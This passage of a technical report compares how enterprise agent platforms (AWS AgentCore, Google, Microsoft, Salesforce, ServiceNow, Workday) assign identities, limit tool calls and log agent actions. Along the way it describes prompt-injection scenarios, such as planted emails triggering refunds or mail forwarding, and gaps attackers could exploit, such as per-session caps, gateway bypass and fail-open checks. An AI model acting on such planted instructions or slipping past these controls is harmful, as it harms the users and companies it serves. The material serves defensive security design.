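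AWS illustrates the exchange with an HR application in which employees can see only their own pay and benefits. An administrator registers the application with AgentCore once. A developer adds a tool that calls the application, without writing any code for the exchange. When an employee signs in to the agent and asks for her benefits summary, AgentCore exchanges her token for one addressed to the HR application. The application applies its usual rules and returns what she would see if she opened it herself.

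In AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange*, the company argues against two simpler designs.

One approach is a shared service identity. The agent logs in as itself and adds a note to each request naming the user it is working for. The service receiving the request can't check the note, so it must trust whatever name the agent gives, and a compromised agent can name anyone. AWS calls this "the textbook confused deputy", and it is close to Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority to write to a file that a user had named.

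The other is to forward the user's token unchanged. The token belongs to the right person, but its audience, meaning the service it was issued for, is the agent's service. A booking system that receives the employee's token must either refuse it or stop checking the audience. If systems stop checking, any one of them that receives the token could present it to the others and act as her there. AWS makes an exception for an agent that serves a single customer and receives tokens already issued for the service it calls, where forwarding can be enough.

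The exchanged token still names the user but has a different audience, meaning the service that accepts it. AWS demonstrates this with TravelBot, a booking assistant for two fictional companies, Acme and Globex. Alice, who works at Acme, signs in and gets a token that lets her call only the gateway. AgentCore exchanges it for a token that still names Alice, is valid only at Acme's booking service, and records which program made the exchange. If someone presents the new token to Globex's service, a check in front of the service rejects it before any application code runs.

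In the demonstration, Alice is allowed to view bookings but not make them, yet her new token lists permission both to read and to write. This happens because Okta, the identity provider in the example, treats the exchange as a request from a program and so does not use Alice's group memberships to limit the scopes. AWS works around this by adding a field that lists what Alice may actually do, which the booking service must check before it allows a write. A service that relied on the standard scope field would let her make bookings. The exchange therefore identifies the user more reliably than it establishes her permissions, and AWS acknowledges that one misconfigured party can silently weaken the whole arrangement.

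It also matters which software applies the user's limits. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an assistant shared by sales and finance staff. The traditional design would give the agent access to every record and have its code add a filter for the user's department. Anyone who got past the filter, through a bug or prompt injection, would have the full dataset. In AWS's version, the agent's own account cannot read the customer table. For each request, the agent exchanges the user's signed token for temporary credentials that give access only to records from the user's department. An attacker could still use prompt injection to misuse those records, but could not reach the other department's.

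The protection is weaker when the same assistant searches a collection of documents. Amazon's permission system cannot check the department filter on a document search, so the agent's code has to add it. AWS acknowledges the difference and suggests a separate collection for each department when a company needs stricter isolation. Users would not notice the difference, since all the answers appear in one chat window.

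AWS also warns against letting an agent take on the user's role in Amazon's permission system, a shortcut that resembles delegation. According to AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, this gives the agent the user's full permissions for the whole session and makes its actions hard to distinguish from the user's. AWS prefers that the agent keep its own identity and carry the user's name in a signed token. It advises companies to set organization-wide policies that bar agents from taking on human roles.

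### Salesforce and outside agents such as Claude

In Salesforce, the identity an agent uses depends on whom it serves. An agent for employees runs in the context of the logged-in user (Salesforce, 2025), so a sales representative gets only the customer records she could open herself.

A service agent, which answers customers on a company's website, usually has no logged-in employee whose permissions it can use. It runs as a dedicated agent user, an account that the company sets up with its own permissions. The agent uses this same account for every customer, so the account needs access to many customers' orders, and its permissions alone cannot keep one customer from seeing another's orders. The tool has to verify the customer first and look up only that customer's records.

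Salesforce also lets companies connect agents built by other firms. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned* uses Claude, Anthropic's model, as its example. Each employee signs in to Salesforce, and every call Claude makes for her runs with her identity and permissions. Salesforce rules out the client credentials flow, in which the agent would log in as itself, because all calls would then run under one identity and the per-user limits would disappear. A refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another sign-in, lets Claude keep working across conversations. If an administrator revokes the token, Claude can no longer act for that employee.

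Salesforce says its own permissions have to limit what an outside agent can do, because the customer does not control which model the agent runs or what its internal safeguards allow, and cannot rely on those safeguards.

Salesforce tells administrators to build a permission set for the agent from scratch. If Claude only needs to identify customers and read their case history, it should have read access to accounts, contacts and cases, and nothing else. This advice is harder to apply than it sounds because the calls run as the employee, with the employee's permissions. A service representative who needs billing data for her own work cannot give it up just because Claude should not see it. A separate account for Claude would solve this, but it would bring back the shared identity that Salesforce has just rejected. The intersection rule would resolve the conflict because it lets the agent hold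 fewer rights than the employee. To limit the agent in this way, Salesforce points to Agent Fabric, a separate product that restricts individual tool calls.

### ServiceNow's dynamic user and AI user

ServiceNow has an explicit setting for whose permissions an agent uses. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, described a release of the software in which the builder cannot save an agent without choosing the identity it runs as. By default, an agent runs as the "dynamic user", meaning whoever invoked it. The alternative is an "AI user", an account whose roles stay the same no matter who invokes the agent.

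A dynamic user can have a role mask, which is a list of roles that the agent may take over from the person. ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) defines the result as an intersection:

agent's roles = user's roles ∩ approved roles

Suppose Dana holds the roles of employee, HR caseworker and system administrator, and the agent's approved list contains employee, HR caseworker and asset manager. When Dana uses the agent, it runs with only the roles they share, employee and HR caseworker, so an attacker who steers it through a malicious support ticket cannot use her administrator role. Role masking is therefore safer than plain delegated access for people with broad rights. However, it works on whole roles, so if an HR caseworker may open every HR case, the agent may too.

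ServiceNow requires a mask for agents that run as the dynamic user. An administrator with sufficient access can bypass the requirement for a particular agent by ticking a box marked "allow all roles" (ServiceNow, *Define security controls for an AI agent*, 2026), but ServiceNow advises against this. Its newer documentation calls the mask "role filtering", though the mechanism is the same.

The AI user suits tasks that people legitimately need done but cannot do themselves. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent with elevated roles will succeed "even when invoked by a user with lower privileges". That wording is close to the first two conditions of Gallo's definition. Such a case is not necessarily a failure, because an employee may be entitled to have the agent make a change that she cannot make herself, but ServiceNow cannot tell from the roles alone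 whether she is.

For an agent that runs as an AI user, the main check on the person is therefore the access list that determines who may start it. The builder can admit people with certain roles, anyone who has signed in, or the public, including guests. Agents without a list used to be open by default. In ServiceNow's Australia release, new installations block access to an agent that has no list. Customers who upgrade keep the open default until an administrator opts in to the new one.

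The two identities can also combine within one workflow. ServiceNow lets a workflow call an agent, which calls tools, and each part has its own settings. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026), the platform checks the person's roles when she starts the workflow, then checks each part against the roles of the part that called it. If every part runs as the dynamic user, roles can only narrow along the way, as Gallo's rule for delegation chains requires.

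Suppose the workflow runs as an AI user with broad HR roles and calls an agent set to "dynamic user". The agent then runs as the AI user, not the employee. The agent's mask limits the AI user's roles, and the employee's roles no longer count. An administrator who reviews only the agent would see the recommended setting and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent has no more access than the person using it. Tools always run as dynamic users, so they likewise take their roles from the agent above them.

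### Workday's two modes

Workday's permission rule depends on whether a person started the task. Workday's *Agent Security* (2026) calls the two arrangements delegate mode and ambient mode.

In delegate mode, the agent acts on a user's request, and Workday applies the intersection rule to the user's permissions and the agent's enabled skills. Workday first checks that the user belongs to a group that may use the relevant skill. It then checks her ordinary permissions, down to individual fields, for the requested data or action. In Workday's example, only recruiters may use a recruiting agent's skill for opening new job requisitions. An employee outside that group cannot use the skill even if her own permissions would let her create a requisition directly. A recruiter without permission to create requisitions would fail the second check.

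Workday states the intersection rule more plainly than the other platforms compared here. Its delegate mode would prevent the payroll manager's leave-booking agent from accessing pay records.

In ambient mode, an event or a schedule starts the agent, and Workday checks only the agent's permissions. The restriction on who may use a skill does not apply because there is no user. An administrator must assign the agent's security group to each area of data or business process that the agent needs. If the agent works in both modes, it has a separate account for each, which Workday's *Setup Considerations* (2026) recommends to avoid confusion over authorization. Someone chatting with the agent then cannot use the broad permissions of its nightly job. But if the nightly job writes a summary of salaries to a page that every employee can open, employees can still read figures they could not have requested.

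In Workday, a delegated access token for one of Workday's own agents is valid for up to 60 minutes, while a token for another company's agent lasts four hours, and customers cannot currently change that. Giving outside agents the longer-lived tokens seems backwards for security, because a customer usually knows less about how those agents store them.

### Unattended work and standing rights

Delegated access seems the better choice when a person is waiting for the answer. An employee can see only her own pay record, and the company can reuse permission tables it already maintains. The intersection rule, which allows only what both the agent and the user are permitted to do, is stricter and protects people with broad rights, but someone has to set permissions for each agent as well as each person.

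Neither works for a job that no user requested. An agent that reconciles invoices overnight or responds to a server alarm has no user token to exchange. It needs standing rights, which are permissions that remain available without a user's request. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* has autonomous agents run only under their own service identity, and Google, Microsoft and Workday all offer an equivalent. ServiceNow runs automatically started agents in what its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) calls a system session, which belongs to no individual user, although a role mask can still limit the agent's permissions.

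Giving an agent its own account is a sound choice for a narrow job, such as processing invoices. Least privilege is practical there because someone can list the permissions the job needs, which is rarely possible for an assistant that takes any request. The account also keeps working when the person who built the agent leaves. It becomes dangerous when the agent using it starts taking requests from people, or when the job involves reading text from strangers. An unattended agent that processes incoming mail has no other requester, so a stranger who writes to it can try to use all of its permissions.

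The builder's credentials also give an agent standing permissions, which is why Microsoft's block on them breaks scheduled agents. They are the worst option for unattended work because the job can do everything the builder can, and nobody is watching when it runs.

A company can instead keep a user's delegated access active while she is away. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* allows refresh tokens for background processes, and AWS can store a user's token so that the agent can retrieve it later without another sign-in. The agent stays within her permissions, but it also has a standing right to use them. It can read her files at any hour for as long as the access lasts, even if she consented months earlier to a task she has since forgotten.

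AWS's guide to authentication patterns recommends the on-behalf-of exchange for interactive, real-time work, while its security blog recommends it for background tool calls where the user has no browser session open. The two recommendations are compatible if the user started the task and then closed the window, because AgentCore still has a token from her. If no user started the job, AgentCore has no user token to exchange.

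Standing permissions also tend to grow. AWS describes teams that respond to an access-denied error by adding the missing permission, without asking whether the agent should have attempted the action. No single addition looks alarming in a review. AWS also warns that the annual reviews many companies use for staff are too infrequent for agents, whose tools and instructions change much faster.

Many agents will need more than one of these arrangements. AWS gives the example of a customer service agent that uses delegated access for a customer's records and its own identity for the company's internal knowledge base. An administrator therefore has to determine whose permissions apply to each tool, because a single agent may use several people's permissions. The table compares the main options.

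| Platform | Whose permissions the agent can use | Default | Exceptions to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The user's or the builder's, depending on the tool's settings | Both available; the builder chooses | Blocking the builder's credentials stops agents that run without a user |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The user's, through an on-behalf-of token; the agent's own; or those of a user account that belongs to the agent | Depends on the flow the developer chooses | Conditional Access policies for agents do not cover on-behalf-of traffic |
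| Google Cloud | The user's, after consent; or the agent's own | A separate identity for each agent; the task and the target system determine which applies | Some outside services accept only an API key or password |
| Amazon AgentCore | The user's, through consent or an on-behalf-of token; or the agent's own | The developer chooses for each system | Department filters on document searches run in the agent's code |
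| Salesforce | The logged-in user's for employee agents and connected outside agents; a dedicated agent user's for service agents | Depends on the type of agent | An outside agent gets all the access its user has unless the company adds further limits |
| ServiceNow | The invoking user's, limited by a role mask; or a fixed AI user's | Dynamic user | Administrators can override the mask; under an AI-user workflow, "dynamic user" means the AI user |
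| Workday | The overlap of the user's permissions and the agent's skills in delegate mode; the agent's own in ambient mode | Depends on whether a user or an event starts the task | Ambient mode checks no user's permissions |

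## How platforms limit tools and individual actions

An agent can use the right person's permissions and still do something that person doesn't want. For example, if a customer service representative can issue refunds, an agent using her token might issue one for any amount, to anyone. To prevent this, the platform has to check each call the model proposes before the tool carries it out.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that this check belongs outside both the agent and its tools. Planted text can override instructions in the agent's prompt. Checks inside the tools are more robust but hard to audit when spread across many tools. AWS therefore favors a gateway, a single checkpoint that allows or refuses each call. AWS sells such a gateway, but the proofs described earlier also support keeping the policy separate from the model.

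Platforms differ most in what information their checks receive. Some checks receive only the name of the tool the agent is trying to call, which limits them to tool gating. Others also receive the values the model filled in, such as the amount of a refund, which per-call authorization requires.

### Amazon's refund rule

AWS previewed AgentCore Policy at its re:Invent conference in 2025 and released it fully on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A company attaches a policy engine, a collection of rules, to the gateway that its agents use to reach their tools. The sample rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* lets users process refunds only if they have the role "refund-agent" and the amount is under $200.

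Suppose a representative with that role asks an agent to refund $150.

1. The model proposes a call to the refund tool with the amount 150. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway, where the representative's token identifies her.
2. The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the tool. It describes the call by its principal (the user named in the token), its action (processing a refund), its resource (the gateway itself) and its context, which includes the amount.
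3. The engine compares this description with every rule. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for permissions, and each one either permits or forbids something.
4. The refund rule matches, because the role is correct and 150 is less than 200. If no other rule forbids the call, the gateway passes it to the tool.

A refund of exactly $200 would fail, since the rule requires a smaller amount and nothing else permits the call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the general test:

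allow = at least one permit rule matches, and no forbid rule matches

The gateway denies calls by default, so an engine with no rules refuses every call. The order of the rules makes no difference. If one rule allows small refunds and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, the gateway blocks a small refund on an older order.

The role comes from the user's token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the amount. Text planted in a customer's email could change the amount but could not push it past the limit. The planted text could still cause a $199 refund to the wrong customer, because the sample rule does not check who receives the money.

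When an agent requests a list of its tools, the gateway's engine also leaves out any whose calls the rules would always refuse. AWS slightly overstates the benefit when it argues that a model cannot try to call a hidden tool, since a planted email could mention the tool by name. The gateway would still refuse the call.

Administrators can set the engine to enforce its decisions or, in AWS's LOG_ONLY mode, only to record them. In LOG_ONLY mode, the engine logs that it would have refused a $5,000 refund, but the refund still goes through. This is a sensible way to test a new rule without interrupting work, but the rule provides no protection until the company switches to enforcement, even though it appears in the settings.

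Enforcement also covers only calls that pass through the gateway. If a developer connects the agent directly to the refund service, the agent's calls to that service bypass the engine.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

AWS lets an administrator describe a rule in plain English, which a language model turns into a Cedar policy. Other software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and values, and converts it into a mathematical formula to look for logical errors. One of AWS's examples of a faulty rule requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, so it can never permit anything. Another allows a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. This kind of analysis is possible because Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests.

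The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. AWS describes a rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the rule by narrowing the exception, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. The new version allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one blocked. AWS's software reports the new version as more permissive.

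The mathematical checks cannot detect a logically valid rule that the administrator didn't intend. If she asked for 200 and the model writes 2,000, the rule passes because it is neither impossible nor always true. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy would rule out this way of drafting. The checks make the practice safer than the ban implies, but someone still has to confirm that the number is right.

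### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A limit of $200 per refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing fifty refunds of $199. Cedar cannot prevent this because it evaluates each request separately. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported in August that AWS had released Dogwood, a language whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, companies now write their AgentCore policies in Dogwood, and every existing Cedar policy remains valid in it.

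An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if an approval was granted in the previous hour. The approval must match the stock and the number of shares, so an approval for 10 shares does not cover a sale of 1,000. Dogwood can also count earlier actions or add up their values, which would let a company cap total refunds as well as individual ones. A commercial product thus includes the kind of session history that Muruaga proposed.

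The same pattern could help when an attacker tries to get Mellafe Zuvic's payment agent to change a merchant's bank account. A rule could permit the change only if an earlier call to a verification tool had approved the same account number. The protection would then depend on that tool and on the attacker being unable to influence its result.

These rules cover only events within one session, so the count restarts with each new session. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session's ID. If that software opens a session for each conversation, a $1,000 cap applies to each conversation, and an attacker who can start ten conversations can get up to $10,000. AWS acknowledges that such limits do not apply across all of a caller's sessions.

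A rule can look back at most 24 hours, and an engine can hold up to 25 such rules. When an administrator adds or updates one, AWS ends the engine's active sessions, which resets their running totals to zero. If another policy refuses the approval step, AWS records that step as an error, and it can never allow the sale to proceed. The gateway and its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region for the rules to control the agent's actions.

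### Google's gateway and its boundaries

Google's checkpoint is Agent Gateway, which Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* still labels a preview. An agent uses its certificate to prove its identity to the gateway, which then checks whether the agent may reach the destination. The destination can be a tool, another agent or an outside web address. The gateway relies on Identity and Access Management (IAM), the permission system that Google's cloud customers already use for people and programs.

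An IAM allow policy grants an agent access to a destination, while a deny policy blocks access even if another policy grants it. A Principal Access Boundary, described earlier, sets an outer limit on what an agent's identity can ever reach. Together they give:

reachable = (allowed − denied) ∩ boundary

If an administrator accidentally gives a support-ticket agent access to payroll, a deny policy blocks that access only if someone thought to name payroll in it. A boundary that allows only the ticket system blocks payroll without anyone having to foresee the mistake.

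Google recommends a newer format that combines allow and deny rules in one policy. In an example from Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, a customer support agent may read tickets but not delete or update database records. A rule can test the name of a tool, the server that provides it, and labels that mark the tool as read-only or destructive. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to software. For destinations the company has not registered with Google, a rule can test the web address and whether the request reads or changes something.

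None of these conditions covers the values that the model passes to a tool. An administrator can permit the refund tool or refuse it, but cannot use these policies to limit refunds to $200. A rule may be able to check a value that forms part of an unregistered web address, such as an account number in a link, but that depends on the other service's design. A rule that permits read-only tools will also permit a tool that edits records if someone has mislabeled that tool as read-only.

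Google's policies name the agent as the principal, so the result is the same whichever employee makes the request. Treating users differently requires another control, such as a delegated credential that the destination checks. AWS's refund rule, by contrast, tests the user's role.

A company can add its own check. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* distinguishes rules that use only a request's headers, which describe the request, from rules that inspect its content. The gateway can pass the decision to custom software, which could read an amount in the request and apply a limit, although someone has to write and maintain that software.

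Like AWS, Google offers a trial mode. Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview* recommends first running the gateway in "dry-run" mode, which logs calls that break a policy but does not block them.

### Microsoft's connectors and the gaps around them

Microsoft spreads these controls over several products. In Copilot Studio, an agent usually reaches other services through connectors, ready-made links to products such as an email system or a customer database. Administrators can use Microsoft's data policies to sort connectors into three groups: business, non-business and blocked. Agents cannot use blocked connectors or share data between connectors in different groups.

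An agent cannot post anyone's salary on a social network if the payroll system is in the business group and the social network is in the non-business group. This restriction resembles Muruaga's ban on dangerous combinations of actions but is much coarser. If payroll and email are both in the business group, the policy does not distinguish between an email to the payroll office and an email to a stranger.

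The same policies can stop makers from publishing agents that anyone can use without signing in, or agents that start automatically when an event occurs. The policies can also block plain web requests or allow them only to chosen addresses. Microsoft has enforced data policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer supports exemptions for individual agents.

Microsoft plans to replace its older data policies with advanced connector policies, which would block every certified connector until an administrator allowed it. An administrator could also allow a connector but switch off particular actions, such as deleting records. The feature became generally available on June 4, 2026, according to a customer notice that itelio republished. Microsoft then added an update saying it had disabled the feature and would announce a new date. The delay is more serious than usual because Microsoft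 offers the new policies as the way to restrict some connectors that the older ones cannot block.

Connector scopes are permissions that describe what an agent's connectors may do. When a maker publishes an agent, Copilot Studio adds these scopes to the agent's identity in Entra. A maker who adds a whole connector gives the agent every operation it offers, while one who picks individual actions gives it only those. The scopes work only through Microsoft's connector platform, so someone who stole the agent's identity could not use them to open a mailbox directly. They restrict which operations the agent can call, but not the values it passes in a call.

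In mid-2026, Microsoft documented two gaps in this arrangement:

- **Channels.** Conditional Access applied to the agent's identity only when the agent ran in Teams. On a website or in another channel, administrators could see the agent's scopes, but Microsoft did not evaluate Conditional Access on the agent's identity for its connector calls.
- **Tools.** Connectors that a company built itself, MCP servers and tools that call a web service directly added no scopes at all. An administrator who reviewed only the scopes could conclude that an agent had little access when it had a great deal.

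Neither gap appears to have closed, though the evidence is thin. Simform, an IT company, repeated the Teams restriction in a later guide. Entra Diff's page *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* lists many revisions to Conditional Access but no extension to other channels. However, the page tracks Entra's documentation, and Microsoft described the gaps in Copilot Studio's documentation, so the page might not show a fix.

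On August 24, 2026, Microsoft began letting companies migrate older agents to Entra Agent ID themselves, and in September it started migrating agents automatically. Companies should therefore no longer need to rebuild older agents to give them an identity. This means more agents can have connector scopes, but the scopes would still be incomplete for agents with custom tools.

Conditional Access evaluates its policies when an agent requests a token, and usually again when the token expires or a critical event occurs, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*. In between, the agent can make many calls with the same token without another policy check. An agent that reaches a service with an API key bypasses Conditional Access because it never requests a token from Entra.

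Microsoft does offer a check on the values an agent passes to a tool. A company can connect Copilot Studio to an outside security service, which the agent consults before every tool call. Under Microsoft's specification, the service receives the user's message, recent conversation and tool results, and the proposed values. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks an agent to email a customer. The recipient is correct, but the call also contains a blind-copy address outside the company, so the service blocks it. A check based only on the tool's name would have missed that address.

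On Microsoft's platform, the customer has to set up the security service that checks tool calls, and the service has to answer within one second. If it doesn't, the agent runs the tool as if the call had been approved. AWS's gateway, by contrast, blocks a call when no rule permits it. Microsoft's approach keeps agents working when the security service is slow, but calls can go unchecked when that service is overloaded. This seems reasonable for low-risk lookups, though a company would probably prefer the agent to stop if the call involves a payment.

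Microsoft has also published a proof of concept in which every agent must get authorization from a central service before it uses a tool. The service can allow the call, refuse it, require approval or hide part of the data. This setup would bring Microsoft's agents closer to AWS's design, but a company would have to build it.

### ServiceNow, Salesforce and Workday

ServiceNow's access lists control only who may start an agent. What the agent can reach afterwards depends on the identity it runs under and any role mask. ServiceNow calls this "a common source of confusion". A company could restrict an agent to HR staff and assume the agent was also limited to HR data, but if it ran as an AI user with wider roles, it could reach much more.

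A user must have at least one role from every agent's and tool's list in the workflow, even the list for a tool her request would never use. If a workflow includes one tool reserved for managers, an ordinary employee's request fails even when she only wants to look something up. This is safe but inconvenient, and a builder might be tempted to fix it by opening the managers' tool to everyone.

The deny-by-default setting on new ServiceNow installations prevents someone from accidentally leaving an agent open to everyone. It does not help when an agent's access list is suitable but the agent itself has too much access, and the lists do not check the values in a call. For sensitive tools, ServiceNow offers a supervised mode, in which a person reviews the action before the agent takes it.

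Salesforce relies largely on permissions it already applied to human users. Object permissions determine which types of record a user can read, create, edit or delete. Field-level security hides particular fields, such as a customer's credit limit, and sharing rules help determine which individual records a user can open. When an agent runs under an employee's login, these rules can block it from opening another team's customer record, even if the model supplies a valid record number. They do not check whether a $5,000 refund is reasonable, because they control access to a field, not the value entered in it.

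The agent also has a limited set of actions, which Salesforce groups by topic. An agent for order management might be able to look up an order or arrange a return, but not schedule an installation. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* tells administrators to separate public actions, such as explaining a returns policy, from private ones, such as changing an account. A private action should run only after the customer has proved their identity. Salesforce supplies tools for this, but each company has to configure them, limit what each action can do and validate the values it receives, for example by enforcing a refund limit. Custom code needs care because developers can write it to run with more access than the user has.

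Workday's delegate mode, described earlier, checks the skill first and then the user's own permissions. The second check can stop an agent from opening a colleague's pay record.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

The rules above are fixed, except for any that an outside security service uses, so they return the same answer given the same user, call, time and session history. They don't stop a harmful call that falls within their limits. If a planted email causes an agent to request a $150 refund, AWS's sample rule allows it because the user is authorized and the amount is acceptable.

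A classifier is a model that estimates whether a piece of text belongs to some category, such as prompt injection. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes classifiers that can examine what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. Checking what the tool returns is important because a stranger's text often reaches the model that way. The same policies that set the refund limit can use the classifiers' scores, so a company could refuse a call when the score for a suspected attack is too high. The rule is fixed, but the score is an estimate, and a cleverly worded attack can get a low one. Google's Model Armor similarly scans prompts for injection and can mask personal data in responses.

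Google Cloud goes further with what it calls semantic governance. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and a language model judges each proposed call against them at the gateway. By default, it also judges whether the call fits what the user asked for. If a user asks for a summary of her calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, the system should remove the call before the agent receives it.

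This check uses the values in the call. Google's example is a rule against automatically processing refunds above $75, which should block a customer's request for $89. AWS would compare the two numbers, while Google has a language model read the rule and decide whether the call breaks it. A plain-English rule can express requirements that are hard to write as a formula, such as verifying approvals before submitting an invoice. For a simple dollar limit, comparing the numbers is clearly better because there is no reason to accept the chance that a language model will make a mistake.

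Judging the user's intent is hardest when the request is vague. In another of Google's examples, Jordan asks an agent to read his new email each morning and process what it can. A message from Sasha contains instructions to forward all of Jordan's mail to an outside address. The judge would probably reject that, but "process what you can" gives it little basis for assessing a more ordinary instruction, such as sending a document to a supplier.

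The limit that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proved for identically worded messages also applies to any judge that works only from the text and the user's request. Google presents semantic governance as an addition to IAM, not a replacement, which seems right. Classifiers and model judges can catch some of what fixed rules miss, but a company shouldn't give an agent wider permissions because it has these checks in place.

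### Which checks see the values in a call

The table compares the platforms' documented checks. For Salesforce and Workday, it covers calls under a user's permissions.

| Platform and check | What the check tests | Does it see the values in the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AgentCore Policy | User, tool, values and earlier calls in the session | Yes, with fixed rules; classifier scores are optional |
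| Google IAM and access policies | Agent, tool name, labels and destination | No, except for values in some web addresses |
| Google semantic governance | The call against the user's request and plain-English rules | Yes, but a language model decides |
| Microsoft data policies and connector scopes | Connectors, operations and some web addresses | No, apart from those addresses |
| Microsoft's link to an outside security service | Whatever the outside service chooses to test | Yes, if the customer sets it up; no answer within a second counts as approval |
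| ServiceNow access lists and role masks | The roles of the user and the agent | No |
| Salesforce object, field and sharing rules | Type of record, field and individual record | Only to identify the record and field; the action's own code must check amounts |
| Workday skill policies and user permissions | Permission to use the skill, then access to the data or action | Only to identify the data or action |

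If a company's platform cannot check the amount of a refund, the company can enforce the $200 limit in the refund service itself. The limit then applies to every agent, including one that bypasses the gateway, and to employees who use the service directly. AWS's objection that scattered rules are hard to audit is fair, but it matters less when the same limit should apply to everyone. If people may refund $1,000 and agents only $200, the service has to distinguish calls made by agents from calls made by people. It can do this with an on-behalf-of token only if the token names the agent as well as the user.

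## What platforms log and what the logs can show

A token that names both the user and the agent also lets the service record both. With both in the log, an investigator can see which agent opened a file and which user it was acting for.

In delegate mode, Workday logs the agent as "By User" and the employee as "On Behalf Of User". In ambient mode, which involves no user, it logs the agent's account as "By User". That label is easy to misread because it refers to the agent, which is a program. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its logs also show both identities when an agent acts for a user. An outside service's log may be less complete. If an agent reads tasks in Jira, for example, Jira receives a credential that represents the user, so it may record only the user.

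### One pay record, three log entries

Suppose Priya asks an HR agent called PayHelper for her latest payslip. Martin, the payroll manager, built the agent. At 10:42 it opens her pay record, number 217. The table shows how an HR system might log this under each arrangement, using Workday's field names.

| Whose permissions the agent uses | By User | On Behalf Of User | What the entry establishes |
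|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's credentials | Martin | blank | Someone or something opened the record with Martin's login |
| Agent's own identity | PayHelper | blank | The agent opened the record, for an unknown person or for nobody |
| Delegated access | PayHelper | Priya | The agent opened the record using Priya's rights |

The entry under the builder's credentials is the most misleading, because payroll managers open pay records all day. If PayHelper had shown Priya a colleague's record, the entry would look just as ordinary, and any suspicion would fall on Martin. An investigator would have to know that PayHelper uses his login, then compare the entry's time with the agent platform's record of who was chatting. That would identify Priya if she was the only user at 10:42, but it probably wouldn't on payday, when dozens of people ask at once.

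When an agent acts under its own identity, the log entry shows that a program acted, and one search finds everything PayHelper did, but the entry doesn't identify the person who made the request. Surapani and colleagues call this the "attribution gap", where the credential is valid but nobody can trace the call to a task that a person authorized. They found it in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a different service from AgentCore, where every call traces back to the agent's service role rather than to a person.

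Delegated access gives the best log entry, but if the token identifies only the user, the log shows Priya alone, as if she had opened the record herself. "On Behalf Of" also establishes only whose rights the agent used, not what Priya wanted. A stranger's email could have prompted the lookup, and the entry would be identical. Cryptographic signatures don't solve this because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something, but not that a person intended the particular result.

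### What each platform keeps

Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, automatically logs conversations with Copilot and with agents built in Copilot Studio if the company has auditing on. According to Microsoft, a record can show the user, the time, and the agent's ID, name and version. It lists each file or email the agent accessed and whether the agent read, created or changed it. If a policy blocked the access, the record can name the policy. The record also flags each resource in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. Microsoft fixed an earlier lapse that left some file data out of Copilot's audit records, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*.

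The common fields that Microsoft lists don't include the values passed to a tool or the login the tool used. Purview could therefore show that Priya was talking to PayHelper, but an investigator would have to check the agent's settings to learn that it used Martin's login to reach the payroll system.

The record also contains the messages' ID numbers but not their text. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that Microsoft stores copies of the text in Exchange mailboxes, where the customer's retention policies determine how long the copies last. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that a customer that sets no policy before it starts using agents risks losing text it later needs.

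Purview also logs administrators' changes, such as publishing or updating an agent, and some changes to settings in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives a retention period of up to 180 days for this data, or 365 with the more expensive E5 license. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by the record and keeps the records for 180 days.

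For agents hosted on its cloud, Google always logs configuration changes but doesn't log data access by default, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. Google classes saving a memory as a configuration change and retrieving one as data access. In the earlier example, where a planted document led an agent to record Alice as an administrator, the default logs would show that the agent saved a memory but not that it later retrieved it.

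Google Cloud's *Manage observability settings* describes two switches in Gemini Enterprise. One turns on technical traces and logs. The other adds the full text of prompts and responses, which Google warns includes personal data. According to Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging*, when the second switch is off, Google replaces the text with a placeholder but still logs document names and the agent's ID. An investigator could then see which documents the assistant used for an answer without seeing the question.

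CloudTrail, the general activity log for Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs from the day a company opens its account. AWS keeps 90 days of management events, such as changes to settings, in a history that nobody can alter. To keep them longer, a company has to store its own copy. CloudTrail can also log data events, which record the use of a resource, but for one of its Bedrock services AWS leaves these off by default and charges extra for them.

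CloudTrail also has an "onBehalfOf" field containing a user's ID. AWS documents it for people who sign in through IAM Identity Center, so it may be missing for companies that use another identity provider.

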